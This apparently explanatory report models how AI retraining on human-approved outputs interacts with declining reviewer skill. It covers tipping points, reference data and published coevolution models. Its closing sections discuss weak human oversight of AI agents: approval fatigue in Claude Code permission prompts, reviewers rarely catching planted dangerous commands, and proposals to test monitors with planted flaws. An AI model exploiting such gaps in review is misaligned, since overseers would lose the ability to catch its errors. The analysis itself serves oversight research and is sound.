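The clinical simulations kept clinicians' skill fixed while the AI retrained. A small mathematical model, called the toy model below, can show what might happen if both changed. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates how the loop could behave but is not evidence that any real loop behaves that way.

Each round, the developer trains the next version of the AI on every output that reviewers approved. The AI repeats mistakes as often as they appear in its training data, so the contamination rate c carries over into its error rate. It also makes new mistakes, for instance because users bring it unfamiliar tasks. If these add d to the error rate each round, then

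next e = c + d,

where c is e(1 − s) / (1 − es), as derived earlier.

Suppose d is 5% and reviewers catch 80% of wrong outputs. An AI's error rate that starts at 10% falls to 7.2% after one round and 6.5% after two, then settles at 6.3%. One that starts at 3% rises to the same level. This level is a stable state, meaning the loop returns to it after a small disturbance.

In a stable state, the next e equals the current one, which gives

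e² − (1 + d)e + d/s = 0.

The smaller solution is the stable error rate. The table also shows es, the share of all outputs that reviewers reject.

| Catch rate (s) | Stable error rate | Outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 5.1% |
| 0.4 | 13.7% | 5.5% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 36.5% | 7.3% |

A catch rate of 0.4 is not unusually low. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty programs that still passed the visible checks. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

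### Why the rejection rate barely moves

When the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the AI's error rate triples, but the rejection rate rises only from 5.1% to 5.8%. This is because, in a stable state, review removes errors about as fast as retraining adds them, and retraining adds 5% whatever the reviewers' skill. Weaker reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors, but they see more errors, so they catch about the same number.

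A company that tracked only rejections would therefore see almost nothing wrong. If skill fell suddenly from 0.8 to 0.3, rejections would first drop to 1.9% and then climb back as errors built up. If skill faded slowly compared with retraining, even this dip would be hard to see.

### Where the stable state disappears

The equation has a second, larger solution, which is 68.5% at a catch rate of 0.2. An error rate below 68.5% moves back towards 36.5%, while one above it rises every round until it reaches the toy model's cap of 100%, where all the AI's outputs are wrong. The range below 68.5% is called the basin of attraction of the 36.5% state, meaning the values from which the system returns to that state.

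As the catch rate falls, the stable state and the boundary move towards each other. They meet at an error rate of 52.5%, when

s = 4d / (1 + d)²,

which is about 0.18. Below that catch rate neither exists, and errors grow from any starting point. This is a tipping point, a value beyond which a stable state disappears and the system moves to a very different one. Mathematicians call this kind a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

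Ecologists have studied the same pattern in shallow lakes. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) describes how a lake can stay clear as fertiliser and other nutrients build up, then abruptly turn murky past a threshold. The water changes little beforehand, much like the rejection rate here.

### When reviewers learn from the AI

So far the catch rate has not depended on the AI, but reviewers may learn what a correct answer looks like partly from the AI's outputs. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) had people do a simulated medical classification task with help from a biased AI. Participants kept making the AI's errors after the help stopped. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* similarly reports that people became more biased after repeated interaction with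 biased AI systems.

The simplest way to add this to the toy model is to let each percentage point of AI error cost reviewers one percentage point of catch rate:

s = b − e,

where b is their baseline skill, the catch rate they would have with an AI that made no errors. (If e is larger than b, s is zero.) The experiments support the direction of this effect, but the one-for-one size is arbitrary.

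Reviewers now need a baseline of about 0.49 to keep the loop stable, compared with 0.18 when their skill did not depend on the AI. At a baseline of 0.50, the error rate settles near 18% and the catch rate near 0.32. A single bad release that pushed the error rate above the 25% boundary would start a runaway.

At a baseline of 0.49, the AI's error rate climbs to 100% without any such accident, but slowly at first. If it starts at 5%, it passes 18% after about 20 rounds, is still below 25% after 90, and reaches 100% by about round 130. The rejection rate stays between 5.6% and 6.0% during the slow stretch, then falls as errors grow faster, because reviewers now share most of the AI's mistakes. When the AI is wrong 42% of the time, reviewers reject only 3% of its outputs.

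Systems also recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, as Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. In the toy model, a small rise in error shrinks by 63% in the next round when the baseline is 0.80, but by only 7% when the baseline is 0.50.

The toy model assumes that reviewers' skill adjusts fully every round, which is unrealistic for a company that retrains every few hours. If skill adjusted only partly each round, the stable states and the tipping point would stay the same, but a runaway would take longer. A brief burst of errors would also do less damage, because the developer could fix the AI before reviewers had absorbed its mistakes.

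Tipping points or alternative stable states also appear in more complex published models, including *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026).

### Adding reference data

Suppose the developer makes a share q of each training set reference data, with correct labels that the AI did not influence. (Earlier, q stood for the share of right outputs that reviewers reject.) Errors can now enter only through the rest, so

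next e = (1 − q)c + d.

With a fixed catch rate and d at 5%, the stable error rates are:

| Catch rate (s) | No reference data | 10% reference data | 20% reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.3% | 6.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 14.7% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 36.5% | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| 0.1 | None | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| 0 | None | 50.0% | 25.0% |

Reference data makes a large difference when reviewers are poor but little when they are good. If q is larger than d, there is no tipping point at any fixed catch rate, because even if every output were wrong and reviewers approved them all, the reference data would remove more error in the next round than retraining added. The result could still be unacceptable. With no working review and 6% reference data, the AI would settle at an error rate of 83%.

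Reviewers who learn from the AI can bring the tipping point back. With a baseline of 0.4 and no reference data, errors keep growing. With 10% reference data, the error rate has two stable states, at 20% and 50%, with the boundary between them at 29%. Two companies with identical reviewers and policies could therefore end up with very different AI systems, depending on their starting error rates. With 20% reference data, there is only one stable state, near 12.5%.

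Having two stable states makes mistakes hard to reverse. Suppose the company with the 20% error rate saves money by cutting its reference data from 10% to 9%. The better state disappears below about 9.4%, so the error rate climbs to 56%. Restoring the reference data to 10% lowers the error rate only to 50%, which is also stable at that level. The company would have to raise its reference data above 12.5% to leave the worse state, and at 13% the error rate would eventually fall to about 16%. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues describe the same effect, called hysteresis, in lakes, which become clear again only at much lower nutrient levels than those at which they turned murky.

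Other theories require less reference data. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a setting like the earlier height example, where the model keeps all its old data. Each round adds a mixture of real and generated data, with no labels to distinguish them. They prove that the estimates converge to the truth if the share of real data is fixed at any level above zero, or even if it shrinks to zero slowly enough. The errors in their setting are random and average out as data accumulates, whereas the toy model discards old data and adds the same 5% of error every round. Even in their setting, convergence becomes very slow when nearly all of each batch is generated.

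Experiments with image generators have given mixed results. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), one type of generator stayed stable on a dataset of small photographs even with equal numbers of generated and real images. On a dataset of faces, it stayed stable only with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones.

### How new errors enter

The formula adds five percentage points of new error even when most of the training data is already wrong. It may be more realistic to assume that new mistakes affect only outputs that would otherwise have been right:

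next e = c + (1 − c)d.

This small change removes the sudden collapse at a catch rate of 0.18. With a fixed catch rate, the stable error rate becomes d/s. It is 25% at a catch rate of 0.2 and rises smoothly as the catch rate falls, reaching 100% at 0.05. The rejection rate is now d, or 5%, at every catch rate above that, so it carries no information about the reviewers' skill.

If reviewers learn from the AI, the sudden collapse still occurs. To avoid it, they need a baseline of at least 2√d, or about 0.45, and just above that value the error rate is only about 22%. Two stable states can still exist, but with less reference data. At a baseline of 0.4 and 5% reference data, their error rates are near 21% and 51%. The link between the AI's errors and the reviewers' skill therefore matters more to the tipping point than the exact formula for new errors.

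The strength of that link matters too. In the original version, if each point of AI error lowers reviewers' catch rate by only half a point, the required baseline falls from 0.49 to 0.37. If each point lowers it by two points, the baseline rises to 0.67, and the collapse begins at an error rate of only about 15%. Developers might be able to weaken the link with little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that participants adopted less of an AI's bias if they had first read that it was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning also helped, although people who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who had worked alone.

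The thresholds also depend heavily on d. The table uses the original formula without reference data.

| New error per round (d) | Catch rate needed if skill is fixed | Baseline needed if reviewers learn from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.72 |

Better training methods could therefore lower d enough to make up for a considerable loss of skill. But d could rise if the developer gave a better AI harder work.

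Another assumption is that the AI copies errors at exactly the rate they appear in its data. If training averaged out a tenth of them, as it can with random errors, that would have the same effect as adding 10% reference data. Reinforcement learning that rewards convincing errors would instead raise the error rate.

### Reviewers who reject right outputs

The toy model assumes that reviewers never reject a right output. If they reject a share r of them, the formulas still work with s replaced by an effective catch rate,

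(s − r) / (1 − r).

With r at 10%, reviewers need a fixed catch rate of 0.26 instead of 0.18, or a baseline of 0.56 instead of 0.49 if they learn from the AI. The rejection rate is higher but still nearly flat. As the catch rate falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the stable error rate rises from 6.5% to 30%, while the rejection rate rises only from 14.6% to 16%.

Reviewers can be much less accurate when the model is wrong. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes an experiment in which people read mammograms with suggestions from a computer. They were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

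If we treat those figures as catch rates and set r to 20%, the effective catch rate is about 0.32 for the very experienced readers, 0.06 for the moderately experienced and zero for the inexperienced. Only the very experienced readers are above 0.18. These estimates are somewhat too low, because a reader can reject a wrong suggestion and then choose another wrong answer, which would still keep the suggestion out of the training data.

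### Whether reviewers notice that errors are increasing

The most important omission is vigilance. People who see more errors may check more carefully, which would counteract the loss of skill. If vigilance raised the catch rate by as much per point of AI error as learning lowered it, the catch rate would stay at its baseline.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out what an ideal reviewer would do. He assumes that a longer check is more likely to find an error and that the reviewer weighs checking time against the harm from a miss. In his main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it is as bad as losing 600. A reviewer who knows the AI's error rate then checks longer as errors become more common, so missed errors stay at about 0.85% of all outputs. In the toy model, such reviewers would hold the AI's error rate at 5.9%.

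Vigilance can work even if reviewers greatly underestimate the error rate, as long as their estimate rises in proportion to it. Suppose they always believe errors are ten times rarer than they are. By Lijo's formula, they would miss errors in about 8.5% of outputs once they began checking, and the AI would settle at a 14% error rate. The formula also assumes that reviewers will find any error given enough time, which is doubtful when they no longer know the right answer.

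People seem to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people searched images for a letter T with help from a simulated AI that was right 50% to 95% of the time, and they were less likely to notice its errors when it was very accurate. A likely reason is that people demand more evidence before reporting a rare target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 29 publications, found this shift but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. In some experiments, making targets rare raised the share that people missed from 10% to 30–40%.

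As an AI got worse, reviewers might therefore become more willing to reject its outputs without getting better at judging them. They would catch more errors but also reject more correct answers, so the effective catch rate would rise by less than the catch rate.

Reviewers might also fail to notice that the AI has become less accurate. For *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Afterwards, only six participants reported noticing a decline, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system.

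In the last ten recordings, where all the advice was wrong, participants gave the right answer 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among the half who had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the experiment, but confidence in their own answers did. The AI got worse within one session, and its display was visibly out of step with the sound in the last part, so doctors might notice even less if an AI got worse over months.

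The first ten recordings give a rough estimate of false rejections. Participants were right 81% of the time with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its mistakes.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people were in the second situation. But most errors that accumulate in a training loop go unnoticed, so reviewers would see few visible failures to keep them alert.

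Participants fixed 51% of the hidden faults in the second half of the study, up from 28% in the first half. By then they had seen how their earlier programs performed in a broader set of tests, but they had also had more practice, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

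## What published models of the loop find

The toy model's thresholds depend on numbers chosen for illustration, so they need to be compared with more detailed models. Five papers from 2026 provide these. Two let people change while the AI retrains. The other three describe human skill more carefully but keep the AI's ability fixed.

### People and AI writing for the same archive

Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, model an online archive, such as Wikipedia, that people and a language model both learn from and add to. Five quantities change over time:

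- the size of the archive
- its quality, meaning the average accuracy of its contents, from 0 to 1
- the model's skill
- people's average skill
- the number of questions people ask the model

Skilled people write more for the archive and ask the model less. The model's answers to questions also produce AI text, and a gate representing editors and moderators admits some of it to the archive. The model learns from the archive and from human feedback. The accuracy of its answers depends on its skill multiplied by the archive's quality. People learn from the archive and from those answers, and they gradually forget.

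The paper runs nine simulations with different settings. In the healthy case, people's contribution rate is ten times the AI's, and people learn mainly from the archive. Both the archive and human skill then grow larger than they would without AI, but quality is slightly lower. Swapping the two contribution rates lowers quality and the model's skill, and human skill stalls.

The worst case combines swapped rates with people who learn more from the AI than from the archive. Human skill falls, so people ask more questions. The answers add poor text to the archive, and the people and the next version of the model learn from it. Both get worse, and the number of questions rises sharply.

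A stricter gate appears to prevent this collapse. So does increasing the rate at which the model learns from feedback, from 0.03 to 0.5. At the higher rate, the model's skill keeps climbing even though the archive's quality falls. In a further simulation with strong feedback, a very soft gate and several other changes, the whole system swings between boom and bust.

The simulations all share a pessimistic assumption about AI. Even a model at maximum skill is only 73% as accurate as the archive it draws on, so AI text always lowers the average. A model that wrote better than the archive's typical contributor would raise the average, but none of the nine cases allows for one.

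The model optimistically assumes that human contributions keep a fixed quality of 0.95, so loss of skill reduces how much people write but not how well. It therefore leaves out the effect that matters most for a training loop, which is that people who lose skill let more errors through.

The case for a stricter gate is also weaker than it looks, because the simulation that tightened the gate raised people's contribution rate from 0.05 to 0.25 and cut the AI's from 0.5 to 0.3 at the same time. Those changes might have prevented the collapse without the stricter gate.

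The gate also differs from a reviewer because the text it admits is no more accurate than the text it rejects. It only limits the volume of AI text, admitting a smaller share when the model is less accurate. Its strictness doesn't depend on human skill. When the model is right 40% of the time, the strict gate admits 2% of its answers and the ordinary gate admits 27%. If tired moderators let one answer in ten through unread, the strict gate would admit about 12%.

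### The fit to Wikipedia

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted part of their model to the English Wikipedia for the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22, while the AI coefficient rose from practically zero to 0.96. They read this as a sign that AI additions have partly replaced human ones.

The fit used only the equation for the archive's size, and the data contain no measure of AI text. The "AI" coefficient applies to page views, which stand in for demand for AI answers, and the "human" coefficient applies to the number of active editors. Anything that made new pages follow page views more closely than editor numbers would therefore have looked like AI writing. Nettasinghe and Zhao call the exercise a proof of concept and say it doesn't validate the coupled system. It also provides no evidence that human skill fell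 or that a collapse is possible.

They also compare PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, with open-source software on GitHub. The simulated PubMed ends with higher quality, while the simulated GitHub ends with more content and greater human skill. Much of this contrast follows from the settings, which gave PubMed a stricter gate and more accurate human authors.

### Feedback from people who know less

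The claim that feedback can rescue the model deserves a closer test, because it depends on who gives the feedback. In the equations, feedback changes the model's skill at a rate of

feedback rate × Q / (Q + 5,000) × (maximum skill − current skill),

where Q is the number of questions people ask. This always pulls the model towards its maximum, however little the people know. The pull even strengthens as they lose skill, because they ask more questions. It is almost nine times as strong when human skill is zero as when it is half its ceiling.

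A simple correction is to multiply the term by human skill divided by its ceiling. The table shows where the model's skill would settle with and without this correction at the high feedback rate of 0.5. These values apply when the number of questions has also settled and the archive has become so poor that training on it alone would take the model's skill to zero. The model's skill starts at 0.3.

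| Human skill, as a share of its ceiling | Model's skill, original term | Model's skill, corrected term |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| 0% | 0.75 | 0 |

The model does best under the original term when its human raters know nothing. Under the corrected term, it ends below its starting point at every level of human skill, so the rescue fails. The 10% row matters most because every simulation starts people at a tenth of the ceiling. In that row, the correction cuts the feedback rate from 0.5 to 0.05, only slightly above the 0.03 at which the model declined in the worst case.

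More feedback could still make up for some lost skill. At 10% skill, a tenfold increase in the feedback rate would restore the original pull. At 1%, the developer would need a hundredfold increase, and at zero, no increase would be enough.

Multiplying by skill is only one possible correction. It is too optimistic in one way, because it weakens the pull toward the truth but never reverses it, and reviewers who prefer convincing errors can push a model away from the truth. But useful feedback may fade more slowly than skill, because people can often recognise a better answer that they couldn't have written. The original term may be a reasonable description of training on automatic checks, which don't depend on what users know.

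Even the original rescue applies to the model's skill, not necessarily to the accuracy of its answers. The simulations start with a model skill of 0.3 and an archive quality of 0.5, which give an accuracy of 29%. If archive quality falls below 0.39, accuracy will be below 29% even at maximum skill.

### Users whose tastes follow the model

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, extend the process that Ferbach and colleagues analysed. In that process, each new model trains on the outputs users picked from the previous one, sometimes mixed with reference data. In the extended version, users' preferences change each round, moving part of the way towards the average of what the new model produces.

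The choice sharpness, τ, sets how strongly users act on their preferences. When users choose between an output that fits their taste perfectly and one that doesn't fit it at all, they pick the first with odds of e^τ to 1, which is about 3 to 1 when τ is 1 and 148 to 1 when τ is 5.

Without reference data, any type of output can become the only one the model generates, which Wei and colleagues call "winner lock-in". If users slightly prefer airplanes to cats, their picks make the next model generate more airplanes, and seeing more airplanes strengthens the preference. If they had slightly preferred cats at the start, the model could have ended up generating only cats.

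Their theorem covers only the last part of the process. For types that have nothing in common, it guarantees lock-in once a single type makes up more than 87.5% of the outputs and users' preferences nearly match that type. In the experiments, lock-in also occurred from much lower starting shares. One image generator started with about 10% airplanes, and simulated users who wanted only airplanes raised the share above 95% in 20 rounds. Users who wanted cats drove the same generator towards cats. In a similar test with GPT-2 and news stories, sport made up more than 90% of the output after ten rounds.

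Reference data can remove this dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preferences have a single equilibrium, which they reach from any start, if

synthetic share × (L_p + 2L_w) < 1.

The synthetic share is the part of each training set that comes from users' picks. The constant L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) limits how much one round of selection can magnify a difference in the model's outputs, and L_w = 2τe^(4τ) limits how much it can magnify a difference in preferences.

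This condition is extremely strict. At a sharpness of 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so the synthetic share has to stay below 0.28%. At the sharpness of 5 used in the main experiments, it has to stay below about one part in ten billion. The experiments' mixed training sets contained 10% to 80% synthetic data, so the theorem covers none of them. Wei and colleagues describe the 10% runs as consistent with the theorem and acknowledge that its constants are worst-case values.

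The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a small example suggests how much room it leaves. Take two types with nothing in common, reference data split evenly between them, and users who choose among many candidates. Suppose the first type has a small lead, with a share of 0.5 + x, and preferences have caught up with the model's output. Selection then raises the lead to about (1 + τ/2)x, and mixing in reference data multiplies it by the synthetic share. The lead shrinks if

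synthetic share < 2 / (2 + τ).

That limit is 67% at a sharpness of 1 and 29% at a sharpness of 5. For ten types and a sharpness of 5, as in the image experiments, it is about 43% by a similar calculation. The runs with 10% or 20% synthetic data therefore probably had one equilibrium, while those with 50% or more may have had several.

The experiments are weak evidence that users' tastes would converge, because they ended too soon. In the main runs, preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so 82% of the starting preference remained after 20 rounds. With 90% reference data, the runs that started with airplane lovers and cat lovers both kept a fairly even mix of images, which is good evidence that reference data can keep a model varied. But the two groups of simulated users still wanted different things at the end.

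Faster drift didn't make lock-in worse, at least at first. When preferences moved 30% of the way each round, they initially drifted towards the model's even mix, which weakened the selection of airplanes. Lock-in came later, once the model's output was no longer even. With a sharpness of 1, the mix stayed close to even for all 20 rounds.

Wei and colleagues also chose which reference data to buy. They wanted each of four kinds of image to keep at least 8% of the output, and assumed that these kinds were the most expensive to collect. Evenly mixed reference data met the target when it made up 80% of the training set, at a cost of 65,600 units. At 50%, it cost less but missed the target for all four kinds. Reference data drawn almost entirely from the four kinds met the target at only 33% of the training set and cost 44,043 units.

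Preference drift isn't the same as loss of skill. The images have no right answer, so a user who has come to like airplanes can still choose what they want, whereas a doctor who has come to accept a wrong dose is mistaken. The users in this model also never lose ability through lack of practice, and selecting images takes no skill. The mathematics comes closest to describing review if the "types" are right and wrong answers and exposure makes the wrong ones look normal. Lock-in on wrong answers would then be possible, but nobody in these experiments had to judge correctness.

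### Reliance on an AI that doesn't change

The remaining three papers leave out retraining altogether and ask when people stop practising. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, follow one person who does some tasks alone and hands the rest to an AI. Let θ be the person's skill and θ_a the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let p be the share of tasks the person delegates. Then

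rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

rate of change of p = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²].

The first equation sets learning from practice against forgetting, whose strength is Δ. The squared terms in the second measure how far the person and the AI fall short of perfect work. Delegation grows when the AI does better than the person and shrinks when it does worse, at a speed set by κ.

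If the person always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at a single level, which is 0.54 when Δ is 2 and the share is 30%. If the person adjusts how much they delegate based on the results, there are two stable states, one with full skill and no delegation and the other with no skill and full delegation.

A saddle lies between the two. It is an equilibrium, but almost any small change moves the person away from it towards one state or the other. With Δ at 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle is at a human skill of 0.5 and 33% delegation. A boundary line runs through it, and two people who start close together but on opposite sides of the line end up in opposite states. Beginners are especially at risk of ending up in the worse state, because at low skill even modest delegation puts them on the side that leads there.

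A better AI lowers this boundary at every level of human skill, so more people end up without skill. It also makes the decline harder to notice, because delegation improves the work for longer. Huang and Vishnoi prove that someone who starts less skilled than the AI eventually does worse with adaptive delegation than they would have without AI, even if the early results were better.

This last result generously assumes that anyone who keeps practising approaches perfect skill, while the AI always stays short of it. If an AI were better than a person could ever become, delegating would keep producing better work, and the theorem's long-run loss of performance would disappear. The person would still lose skill, and that loss is what matters if their verdicts become training data.

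People may also learn by studying what the AI produces, and adding this to the model raises the low-skill state above zero. If learning from the AI is as strong as forgetting, skill in that state settles at half the AI's level. Huang and Vishnoi haven't calibrated their model to real people, but they describe how to do so by recording how much people delegate and testing their unaided work at intervals.

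### The threshold at 0.85

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a similar pair of equations and adds social pressure to adopt AI. Its main claim is that human capability collapses abruptly once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance. In simulations of 100 people, average human capability stayed above 0.80 when the AI's was below 0.80, but ended at 0.59 with an AI at 0.85 and at 0.16 with an AI at 0.90. On the paper's average of four benchmarks, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

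The threshold comes from the simulations. In the equations themselves, the high-skill state survives until the AI matches a full expert. Park and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation, which pushes people across the boundary early. The starting point probably contributes too. The simulated people began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about 10% of their work, and they delegate more when the AI outperforms them. A population that began at 0.95 might well have stayed in the high-skill state with a better AI. Changing the other settings moved the threshold within a range of roughly 0.82 to 0.92.

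The paper's main comparison with data uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The fit covers 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022 and explains 94.6% of their variation with three parameters. However, it uses only the equation for skill and replaces delegation with each country's rate of internet use. It does not include AI capability, so it can't test a threshold in AI capability. The scores also provide almost no evidence about AI chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022.

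The high percentage is also less impressive than it looks, because countries' scores differ much more from one another than they change over time. Even a flat line at each country's first score would fit much of the variation. Internet use rose while schools and societies were changing in many other ways, and Park and colleagues accept that their data can't establish a cause.

They set the speed of forgetting from one reported decline in each of four fields. Their figure for medicine, 2% a week, comes from the colonoscopy study, so it is subject to the same doubt about whether AI caused that drop. They acknowledge that a single number can always be fitted to a single decline, and they call the threshold a hypothesis.

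In their simulations of remedies with an AI at 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks unaided raised final human capability from 0.16 to 0.31. That is a 92% increase, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full capability. Requiring 40% raised it only to 0.53.

### When people differ from one another

Average skill can hide differences between people who have kept practising and people who haven't. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* models each person's skill separately, with skill rising while they work alone and falling while they use AI. In the model, people occasionally compare results with someone else and may copy that person's way of working. The reward for using AI shrinks as more people use it, because their work becomes more alike.

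A calculation based on average skill gives two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and one with widespread AI use and low skill. Both exist when the benefit of AI is between 0.33 and 0.92 on the paper's scale. When the calculation tracks individual skills, and skills change about as fast as people switch methods, the range is narrower, from 0.79 to 0.96. If skills change nearly three times as fast as people switch, the range and the tipping point both disappear.

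The reason is that people who keep working alone stay skilled while other people's skills decline, so working alone remains attractive to copy even when the population's average skill has dropped. The formula for the tipping condition divides the self-reinforcing effect of skill loss by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch.

The same mechanism opens a skill gap between AI users and people who work alone. The paper compares groups in which 40% of people use AI and average skill is 0.60. When ρ is 0.03, its formula for the skill gap gives an average skill of 0.58 for AI users and 0.61 for people who work alone. When ρ is 3, the averages are 0.15 and 0.90.

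The quality of the training data therefore depends on who gives the verdicts. A company that learns from its own users' clicks gets verdicts from people with a skill of 0.15. If it hired reviewers who still work alone, their skill would be 0.90. A weaker tipping point in the population could thus come with worse training data, unless the developer chose carefully whose verdicts to use.

Another awkward result in the paper is that more varied AI output removes one reason to stop using AI, because it makes AI-assisted work more distinctive. In one example, widespread use collapsed only when the benefit of AI fell to 0.79. With more varied output, the benefit had to fall to 0.65.

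### What each model can be used for

| Model | What changes | What stays fixed | What it was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nettasinghe and Zhao | Archive size and quality, AI skill, human skill, questions | Quality of human writing; effect of feedback and gate at any level of human skill | Growth of Wikipedia, using one of the five equations |
| Wei and colleagues | AI outputs and users' preferences | Users' ability to choose what they prefer; reference data | Image and text generators with simulated users |
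| Huang and Vishnoi | One person's skill and delegation | AI skill, in the main model | No real data |
| Park and colleagues | Human capability and delegation | AI capability | One decline in each of four fields; school tests in 15 countries |
| *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* | Each person's skill and use of AI | AI performance and variety | No real data |

No model in the table makes the AI's training depend on how well people can judge it. The toy model does, but it leaves out people's decisions about how much to delegate. Combining the two could change the outcome, because in Huang and Vishnoi's equations people take work back when the AI does worse than they do. If poor human verdicts made the AI worse, people might start practising again, which would partly correct the loop.

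That correction would come late for anyone who had lost most of their skill, because the AI would have to become worse than they were. It also requires somebody to notice that the AI has become worse. Huang and Vishnoi assume an outside evaluator, such as a teacher or a benchmark, who grades every piece of work correctly. In a loop that trains on human review, the person grading the AI may be someone whose own skill has faded.

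## Detecting drift when reviewers and model move together

A company without an outside evaluator can at least track how often its reviewers reject the AI's work. If the rejection rate falls from 8% to 3%, the AI may be making fewer mistakes, or the reviewers may be catching fewer of them.

| | Before | If the AI improved | If the reviewers declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error rate | 10% | 3.75% | 10% |
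| Catch rate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Outputs rejected | 8% | 3% | 3% |
| Contamination rate | 2.2% | 0.8% | 7.2% |

More rejection data won't show whether the AI is making fewer errors or reviewers are catching fewer of them. The rejection rate is the error rate times the catch rate, so any two values whose product is 3% fit the data equally well. Agreement between reviewers and the AI doesn't help either, because reviewers accept 97% of its outputs in both cases. If reviewers also learn from the AI what a good answer looks like, both can move away from the truth together and still agree. This joint drift is how the toy model's rejection rate could stay nearly flat while errors multiplied.

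Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a real example of the ambiguity. It asks for permission before it runs commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, rejections fell from 7% to 3%. Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have stopped reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". The mix of requests was also changing, since by June 2026 almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking.

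Reviewers' standards also affect the rate. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes, the share of notes flagged for errors went from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to hide known errors among the ordinary outputs. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, their catch rate is about 0.3. Dividing the 3% rejection rate by 0.3 gives a model error rate of 10%, so the AI hasn't improved. The 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 22% to 40%, which puts the error rate between 7.6% and 13.7%. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out 3.75%. The developer has to remove the planted errors before training, or the 70 that reviewers missed will become approved examples.

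Other industries already test their reviewers with planted cases. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note that US airport security projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images. Clinical laboratories have to process samples with known results, without seeing those results first. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring what share of planted flaws gets past both an AI company's automated monitors and its human reviewers. Companies have tested the monitors this way, but they say nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers.

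To measure reviewers' skill, a company would have to put flaws directly into their queue. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50 of them, so flaws scattered through the agents' work would almost never reach a person.

Anthropic tested how well people check Claude Code's permission requests by hiring 1,053 testers and swapping one request in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands. They rejected about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, although testers who got through that many may have been less careful from the start. They also worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. Even so, the testers caught very few errors that were meant to be obvious.

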